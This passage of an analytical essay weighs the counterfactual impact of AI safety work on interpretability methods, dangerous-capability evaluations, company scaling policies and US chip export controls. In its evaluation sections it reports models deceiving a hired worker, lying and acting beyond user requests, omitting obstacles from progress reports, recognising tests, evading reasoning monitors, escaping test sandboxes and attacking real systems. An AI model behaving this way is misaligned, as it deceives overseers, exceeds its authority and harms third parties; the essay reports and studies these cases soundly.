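In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, questioned the reason for using sparse autoencoders. At OpenAI in 2019, Cammarata had worked with Chris Olah, who later led Anthropic's interpretability research, on the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, a car detector in Inception v1 seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now considers this a misreading. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata writes that nothing later in the network reads the supposedly hidden car signal back out, and that nobody, to Cammarata's knowledge, has published a second circuit of this kind. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a neuron that fired for both cats and cars was detecting a V shape they share.

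Cammarata argues that neurons mostly add functions related to those they already have. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the essay's term for a neuron's positive or negative side) had one main function, and another 7 per cent had two related functions.

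The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), states that the belief that neurons are hopelessly complex "led much of the field to focus on learned feature spaces". This is a claim of redirection, though it comes from a company promoting the alternative.

Anthropic published similar findings on 23 November in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. These triggers look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name John. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. The paper came out about a month after Cammarata's essay, which is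 a short time for such a study, so the work may well have begun independently.

Critics think the new optimism goes too far. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of one) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. So even if each neuron is readable, the whole computation may still be too large to follow.

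Neurons haven't beaten the simple methods in practical tests either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, but that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A field that had stayed with neurons would probably not have had a better detector of harmful text than the linear probe.

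### Was the concentration avoidable?

On one reading of the dates, somebody would almost certainly have published a sparse autoencoder method for interpretability by 2024, provided that the 2022 work on superposition had appeared. The technique was decades old in other fields, Yun had applied a closely related method to transformers, and two organisations were testing autoencoders within three months of *Toy Models of Superposition*. That is far more competition than the average scientific project faces.

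On the other reading, the field did not have to concentrate on the method, because that focus grew from one interpretation of a few examples by a small group that went on to shape research at several laboratories. Both readings can be true, since a method's discovery can be inevitable even if the method did not have to dominate the field. If half of the 50 full-time posts in 2024 were devoted to sparse autoencoders for two years, that was 50 person-years, some of which might have gone to work on neurons or probes.

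The evidence against neurons in 2023 came from more than one circuit. When Anthropic rated the neurons of its one-layer model for clarity, the median score was 0 out of 14. An automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its loosest measure. Cammarata now blames weak tools and older network designs. If that is right, a sceptic in 2023 would have had trouble making the case for neurons, and an earlier return to them might have failed.

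The concentration was also easy to reverse. Google DeepMind turned away from the shared method about 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted over the past year from fully decomposing networks to work likely to help safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. New evidence influenced the field's later choice of methods more than its early choices did. If early prominence did redirect interpretability, most of the effect lasted two or three years, although Shone and Dunlap note that few of today's tools use neurons.

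Researchers could test the two readings by applying the 2026 methods to models from 2023, starting with Anthropic's one-layer transformer. If its neurons are still unreadable, the field had to wait for better models. If they are readable, researchers could repeat the analysis with only the tools available in 2023. If that also worked, it would mean that researchers could have made the case for neurons three years earlier, and that the shared choice of method delayed it.

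The laboratories' records would also help. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind began their autoencoder projects before October 2023, they were probably responding to the same problem as Anthropic. If they began afterwards and never seriously considered neurons or probes, Anthropic's prominence is the more likely cause. Groups with little connection to these laboratories would be the best comparison, but by 2024 almost everyone in the field had read the same papers.

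## Evaluations: fast followers and copied templates

Safety testing is an even more closely knit field than interpretability. Companies have publicly copied one another's testing policies. Because the policies are dated and sometimes acknowledge their sources, we can use them to study what a fast follower tells us about a first mover's impact.

Suppose one company publishes a safety policy in January and a rival publishes a similar one in September. If the rival would have written much the same policy a year later anyway, the first company sped it up by a year. If the rival would never have written one, or would have left out any condition for stopping, the first company also shaped what the rival adopted. The policies are eight months apart in either case, so telling which happened requires knowing what the rival was planning in December, before the first policy came out.

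### How long one company can hold something back

Fast followers also limit how long a leader can delay a system by withholding it. If nobody else can match the system for L months and its developer withholds it for x months, the delay is min(x, L), the smaller of the two. A developer with a three-month lead that withholds its system for a year therefore delays it by only three months, and spends the other nine behind its rivals.

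Nobody knows L exactly, and using its average overestimates the delay. If the lead is equally likely to be one month or seven, it averages four months, which implies that a four-month hold delays the world by four months. But the hold delays the world by only one month if the lead is one month, and by four if the lead is seven, for an average of 2.5 months.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight. The best open-weight models were still some months behind in December 2026. On these figures, a leading company that withheld a dangerous capability for two years might keep it from the public for three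 to seven months, if the other leading companies also withheld it.

Those companies are closer together than that. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's own comparison, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scores only 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work. L may be a few weeks between companies this close.

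However, the measured gap can understate L, because followers learn from what the leader releases. Some train their models on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. If a follower needs three months to catch up with access to the leader's model and nine months without it, a leader who withholds the model has a nine-month lead. A leader who keeps the model private but announces what it can do loses part of this advantage, because rivals learn what is possible.

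Companies can also extend L by holding back together, because L then depends on their lead over the nearest company outside the agreement. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground, and proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability limits. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should lie.

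### Who began testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause serious harm, either on its own or by helping someone else. In 2022 Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started a team to run such tests at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. The team, called ARC Evals, became independent in late 2023 and changed its name to METR.

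ARC Evals' first well-known test was of GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) describes how ARC Evals checked whether early versions of the model could acquire resources, copy themselves and avoid being shut down. They could not do so reliably. In one exercise, the model claimed to have poor eyesight and got a worker on the TaskRabbit website to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

OpenAI had also recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 for other dangers, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Without ARC Evals, it would have tested for most of the same things at the same time. But it might have omitted the test of whether a model could survive by itself on the internet, a risk that few people outside AI safety worried about then.

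DeepMind followed soon after, in May 2023, with *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, cyberattack and "self-proliferation", and proposed that companies use the results of evaluations for them to decide how to train, secure and release their models. But people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center co-wrote it with DeepMind staff. It therefore shows that the idea had spread among the leading laboratories by the spring of 2023, but gives little evidence about whether any of them would have had it alone.

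Governments followed in 2023. Britain set up a taskforce on advanced AI, whose first progress report that September named ARC Evals among its partners. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, when the United States announced its own institute. Christiano later led AI safety at the American institute, and Geoffrey Irving, who had built OpenAI's first RLHF team for language models, became chief scientist at the British one.

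ChatGPT had alarmed ministers in many countries, so both governments would probably have created some body to examine AI even without the safety researchers. The US standards agency that housed the American institute had already published guidance on managing AI's risks in January 2023, which broadly covered matters such as bias, privacy and reliability. Without the researchers, an institute might have opened on nearly the same date and spent its first years testing for problems like these. The institutes' focus is therefore a better candidate for redirection than their existence.

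Britain's institute has kept this focus through a change of government and a change of name, to the AI Security Institute. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports tests for much the same kind of danger that ARC Evals tested for, but in far more capable models.

### From one policy to a template

ARC Evals also proposed what companies should do with the results. Under a "responsible scaling policy", a company states in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous to handle with its current safeguards, tests for them as it builds larger models, and stops if it finds them before better safeguards are ready. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. ARC Evals published its own description a week later.

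Before its AI summit that November, the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, including how they would respond as their models grew more capable. OpenAI announced on 26 October that it had a new team and was writing a policy, and it published its *Preparedness Framework* on 18 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed on 17 May 2024.

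| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Safety levels for a whole model, named after those for biological laboratories | Four grades of risk in each of four categories | "Critical capability levels" in each of four areas |
| When to test | After every fourfold increase in effective compute | After every twofold increase | After every sixfold increase |
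| What happens at a threshold | Pause training if the next level's safeguards are not ready | Stop developing a model that is still "Critical" after safeguards | Draw up a response plan |

All three companies tied their tests to effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Each chose a different interval between tests. They also disagreed about which dangers to track. Only OpenAI made persuasion a category, and it dropped that category in 2025. The companies evidently shared an outline but worked out the contents themselves.

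Testing was the part most likely to have happened anyway. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy, seven companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release, including for biological, cyber and self-replication risks. All three companies in the table were among them, Google DeepMind through its parent. DeepMind's paper in May had linked tests to decisions about training, but none of the three had said publicly what result would make it stop.

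The template therefore added thresholds and conditions for stopping. It is hard to say how much OpenAI needed Anthropic's example for these. Its October announcement came only five weeks after Anthropic's policy, which suggests that OpenAI had begun work on a similar plan earlier, although a company in a hurry can announce a policy before writing it. Drafts from the summer of 2023 would settle the matter. If they already contained thresholds and stopping conditions, Anthropic's example sped OpenAI up by at most a few months. Google DeepMind had longer to study the others' policies, but its own was the weakest on stopping conditions, which it largely left out. It is therefore easier to believe that its document as a whole depended on Anthropic's example than that its stopping conditions did.

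Later companies had less choice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They promised to publish their own frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. METR counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025, among them Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that the policies shared many elements, including capability thresholds, protection for the model's weights, and conditions for halting deployment or development.

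A company such as Meta more likely published its safety policy because governments had set a deadline than because it already planned to. Governments could set that deadline partly because three companies had shown that such a policy could be written. If Anthropic had published nothing, the British officials preparing the summits might have drafted their own list of requirements, which would probably have differed from a policy that companies had designed for their own use.

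The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to adopt a safety framework. California's SB 53, signed that September, requires large developers to publish one and follow it. Both apply above set amounts of training compute, and both largely let the developer decide which capabilities would be too dangerous and what to do about them, as the voluntary policies had.

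### What lasted and what did not

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The new version of its policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks all developers should do, and requires it to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. This argument combines the min(x, L) limit with the claim that after L months the leader would be a less careful company.

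The original commitment lasted 29 months and had some effect, though it never caused a long halt. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its next level of safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The commitment gave staff a reason to have those safeguards ready by the release date.

OpenAI had already added a clause in April 2025 allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. So competition eroded the most demanding part of the template, the stopping rule, while the thresholds, tests and published documents survived and became law. The stopping rule resembles the urn in which outside forces pull every starting mixture towards the same result.

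The stopping rule later mattered at OpenAI. In July 2026, its models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The following month, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework.

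Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay perhaps the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the companies had reversed their usual roles, and that most of the framework OpenAI was applying dated from 2023.

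A threshold that OpenAI had written down three years earlier, partly following another company's example, therefore contributed to a delay. It is unclear how much it contributed, because OpenAI's models had just broken into somebody else's computers and the company might have paused without any framework. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it hadn't paused.

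The delay was also short. OpenAI later reported that it had restarted the large run on 28 August under stricter requirements, and it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's 2023 rule had been to stop developing any model that was still Critical after safeguards, and the company released this one with stronger safeguards. Under such a framework, crossing a threshold means more work before a release but seldom prevents it.

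### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and expected a major improvement in work without human help.

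OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Its customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a new flagship, depending on the starting day in October, which is unknown. The tests had stopped one model, but in the meantime OpenAI released two smaller ones from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

The delay was probably shorter for the world as a whole, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and rivals were releasing models of similar ability that autumn. By min(x, L), the decision cannot have delayed anything by more than seven weeks, and the delay may be close to zero for any ability that Claude Fable 5.2 also had.

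In the plainest sense, the tests changed the model as well as the release date, because GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public. But OpenAI held it back because of its behaviour, and there is little evidence that its successor behaves better. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety findings that OpenAI published with the new model. On most alignment evaluations, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the flagship released in September. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

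These comparisons are with the September model, but the comparison that matters here is with the shelved model. If GPT-6.1 Astra was much more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, then returning to the earlier level was an improvement on what OpenAI would otherwise have released. On that reading, the tests kept alignment from getting worse between September and November but did not make it better.

The floor may also have been low, because doing "about as well as GPT-6 Astra" isn't much of a recommendation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called GPT-6 Astra a significant step forward in alignment. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it set off about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute tested the same model before its release in simulated cybersecurity exercises, with its cyber safeguards switched off to see what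 it would attempt. In those exercises, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be right, because OpenAI measured everyday work and the institute measured a situation chosen to bring out a particular danger.

Some indirect evidence suggests that OpenAI changed the model's behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports nearly the opposite complaint from early testers of its successor, who saw it declare tasks finished too early and get stuck in unproductive loops. OpenAI replied that some of the testers had missed last-minute improvements. Training a model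 to be less persistent might well make it give up too soon, but premature stopping is also a common fault, so the complaints are only a hint that OpenAI made such a change.

OpenAI's description fits a delay better than a redirection. Its November statement, as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, lists GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it held back when it "needed more time to meet safety standards". The company added that stronger demands for evidence slow its releases. If GPT-6.2 Astra is mostly the shelved model with further training, the tests gave OpenAI some extra weeks for alignment work. If OpenAI changed its training methods because of what it found, and keeps the new methods, the effect could outlast this model. A record of how the two models' training differed would distinguish these cases, as would testing GPT-6.2 Astra on the tests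 that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and publishing both scores.

### How much safety the tests establish

A test can redirect a company only if its result is believable enough to act on. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but it based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do great harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

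An assurance of safety based on a model's limited capability stops holding as capability grows. A company can use it to justify releasing its present model, but needs a different justification for the next one. If tests can only show that a model is too weak to be very dangerous, a few extra weeks of testing help mainly by giving researchers time to invent better tests. Those weeks would improve safety directly if tests could prove a model safe.

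Evaluation awareness makes the problem harder, because if a model recognises most tests and behaves well in them, a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Mowshowitz argues that we should expect alignment tests to become more misleading over time, so if a later model only matches an earlier model's score, developers are losing ground. This inference is plausible, but it depends on how much better test designers have become at disguising their tests.

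METR's review also shows that an independent evaluator can add to a company's own tests, because METR, unlike Anthropic, had no commercial interest in the conclusion. If METR had not existed, a consultancy or a government institute might have written a review, since companies increasingly want an outside opinion. That review would have come at around the same time, but a firm that depends on the companies' fees might have been more reluctant to write that a client's evidence was inadequate.

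### One measure of progress

METR has probably influenced how people talk about AI more through one graph than through its safety reviews. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to AI models released since 2019. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's results to find what they call its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

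The curve is p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, at which the chance of success is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls. With h = 60 minutes and β = 1, a model succeeds on 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had similar results, with a horizon of about an hour at 50 per cent success and about 15 minutes at 80 per cent.

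The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months most recently. Over two years, the slower rate would multiply the horizon by about 11 and the faster rate by 64.

The measure caught on because it turned scattered test scores into a quantity that is easy to picture, and forecasters and journalists soon built on it. Richard Ngo had already proposed in 2023 that AI systems be described by how much time human experts would need to match them. METR did the slow work of paying people to do the tasks and timing them. Somebody else would probably have produced a general measure of progress within a year or so, and Epoch AI did publish one in 2025. But Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks into an abstract number, which would have been less useful for discussing when AI could do a week's work unsupervised.

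So the measure's form could more easily have been different than its date, and that form has drawbacks. It draws attention to software tasks that a computer can mark and to a 50 per cent success rate, which is far too low for most jobs. METR's own work shows that such a score can be a poor guide to practical usefulness. In a randomised trial with AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The measure has also become less precise as models have improved, because few of METR's tasks are long enough to test the best ones. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a range from 6 to 98.

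### Whether evaluations speed up what they measure

Critics of evaluations argue that they can speed up capabilities development. A graph that shows the public when AI will do a week's work also informs investors and gives developers a target. Evaluators also have to get the best performance they can out of a model, because a weak attempt might miss a danger. Their methods for doing so are useful to anyone building a product.

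METR measured the second effect in 2024, when it compared ways of making GPT-4 a better agent. OpenAI's further training had raised the model's success rate on METR's tasks by 26 percentage points. METR's improvements to the prompts and tools around the model added about 8 points, which could have been due to chance. An outside evaluator working on a finished model seems to add little to what the model's developer does anyway, and developers have strong commercial reasons to look for the same improvements.

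The graph's effect on investment is harder to measure. Customers will pay for agents that can work for hours without help, so companies would have trained models for long tasks even without METR. But the graph's clear trend may have brought some of that spending forward. As with ChatGPT, the size of that effect depends on how soon investors would have noticed the trend without the graph, and by 2025 companies were advertising how long their agents could work.

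Evaluations may do more to hasten deployment, by giving a company a procedure for releasing models it has found dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High thresholds for biology and AI self-improvement, and OpenAI released it with safeguards for each. Without a framework, a cautious board might have hesitated longer over such a model. But competition makes it more likely that the board would have been less cautious and released the model with fewer safeguards and no public account of the risks.

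Some tests have also caused harm directly. The models that compromised Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, and the AI Security Institute lists several recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real targets after being told only to complete a cybersecurity test. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing environments. After monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to reach the internet in September 2026, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

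## Compute policy: delay, diversion and numbers written into law

Company safety frameworks use computing power to decide when to test a model. Governments have used it in two other ways. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. Since 2023, American and European governments have also placed extra duties on developers who train a model using more than a set number of calculations. AI safety researchers helped shape both policies, but many officials had other reasons to act.

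### What the chip controls restrict

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that anyone exporting the most powerful AI chips to China would need a licence, which it would usually refuse. The rule also covered machines for making advanced chips, so that China could not easily produce its own.

A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a score of at least 4,800. The score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its connections ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

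Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and later with the H800, a similarly slowed version of the faster H100. It could sell both to China until October 2023, when the department stopped using connection speed to decide which chips to restrict. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In their first year, the controls hindered Chinese developers less than they seemed to.

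### Who wanted them

American officials had been restricting China's access to chips for years. In 2015 the Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying Chinese supercomputing centres that the department linked to nuclear weapons research. From 2018 American officials pressed the Dutch government not to let ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, sell them to China. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which names companies that Americans may not supply without a licence, and in 2020 it cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese factories that made its best chips. It added SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to the list that December. These officials worried about weapons, spying and China's growing power, but hardly at all about AI escaping human control.

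In 2019 Jason Matheny, who had published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. In 2020 two of its researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, proposed that democracies jointly withhold chip-making machines from China. A national commission on AI that included Matheny made a similar recommendation in March 2021. Matheny joined the White House that month and worked there on technology and national security until mid-2022. Khan moved to the National Security Council.

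Khan and Flynn's published plan was to withhold chipmaking machines from China so that it would keep depending on imported chips. The 2022 rule went further and withheld the best chips as well. The Commerce Department justified the rule by citing China's military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

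Some tightening would almost certainly have come without the safety researchers, since the trend was seven years old. It might well have been a longer list of banned companies, as in the past. A Chinese firm can get round such a list by setting up a new company, but a rule that covers a whole country and every chip above a certain speed is harder to evade. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are mainly about advanced AI and only secondarily about semiconductors. That focus is the most plausible contribution of people who had spent years thinking about computing power as an ingredient of AI.

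They may also have brought the rule forward. It came out about eight weeks before ChatGPT. A government already restricting China's chip industry would surely have noticed AI chips soon afterwards, so the speed-up was probably between a few months and two years. Internal drafts from 2021 and 2022 would narrow this estimate if they showed who first suggested a limit for the whole country and what else officials were considering.

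### Years behind in chips, months behind in models

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, is on course to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia. Its flagship chip is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Somala and Bye (2026) multiply these two gaps in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia that year. They estimate that Huawei is about four years behind and expect the gap to stay about that size until 2030.

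The gap is just as clear at Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used the number and size of cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the site could use, and estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to judge which chips it probably held. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, or 3 to 12 per cent across the range. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

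China is much shorter of chips than of buildings and electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a little more than twice as much. In September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

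The October 2022 rule did not cause all of this delay. SMIC already lacked ASML's best machines and would have lacked them even without the rule. Another bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor, which the United States did not restrict from export until December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories start producing the memory.

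Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that they would catch up in 2025, but they had not quite done so by the end of 2026. RAND's broader point was that a country's total stock of chips determines how widely it can use AI, even when its best model is nearly as good as a rival's. If that is right, the controls have limited how much AI China can run more than they have delayed its best models.

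### Where the demand went

Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best chips found other ways to get computing power, including smuggling. More than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about a million of them. Huawei's output for 2026 comes to about 750,000 H100-equivalents, if each of its 1.5 million chips is half as fast as an H100. On these rough figures, the restricted chips that have reached China provide more computing power than China's largest chip designer makes in a year.

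Others rented chips in countries where Nvidia could still sell them, which was a loophole in the rule and required no smuggling.

A third response was to use chips more efficiently. According to SemiAnalysis, Chinese companies process users' requests in very large batches and use separate chips for reading a prompt and writing the answer. Scarcity gave them a strong reason to do this, but American companies also want to cut costs, and many of these methods would have spread anyway.

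The switch to Chinese chips could be the longest-lasting response. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and said that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial traffic from real users. In a two-hour sample, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first word, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Most of the input had already been processed and stored, which makes a fast response easier.

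DeepSeek's announcement concerned running a finished model. Training one is harder, because thousands of chips must work together for weeks. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips delayed the training of an earlier model. Huawei said that its chips helped train V4, which came out in April 2026, but Quartz (2026) notes that outsiders don't know how much. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

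Other reports describe much larger sites than Horinger. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, describes one that uses only Chinese chips and was partly switched on in July. Cottier and Bye found nothing that far ahead of Horinger a few months later, so most of that gigawatt was probably not yet in use.

### Reversals and the current rules

| Date | Change to American rules |
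|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the A100, the H100 and chip-making machines |
| October 2023 | Licences for the A800 and H800 too |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets limits on chip exports worldwide |
| April to July 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence for the H20, a weaker chip made for China, and then gets permission to resume sales |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | The government agrees to consider sales of the more powerful H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue |
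| November 2026 | Licences for renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

The 2025 reversals had little to do with AI risk. People had defended the limits on chip sales as a security measure, but the government came to use them as a bargaining tool. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States had to resume sales to get China to restart its shipments of essential materials.

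The rule of 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is a total score of 12 million, on the same scale on which the A100 scores 4,992. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese customer can rent roughly 760 of them before the rule applies. Data centres that already rent out more than that have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government said in May 2025 it would not enforce.

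EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into the Megaspeed case, which involves suspected chip diversion in Singapore. The rental rule already seems to have had some effect, since SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled.

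### Did the controls buy time or build a rival?

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that export controls bought time. It calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Somala and Bye's figures support this. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would provide four times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year.

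Extra time helps AI safety only if somebody uses it to reduce risk. A longer American lead lets the leading companies hold back a dangerous model for longer before anyone matches it, but they can also use the lead to develop AI faster. The export controls may also have made it harder for the American and Chinese governments to agree on limits, and counting chips would not measure that harm.

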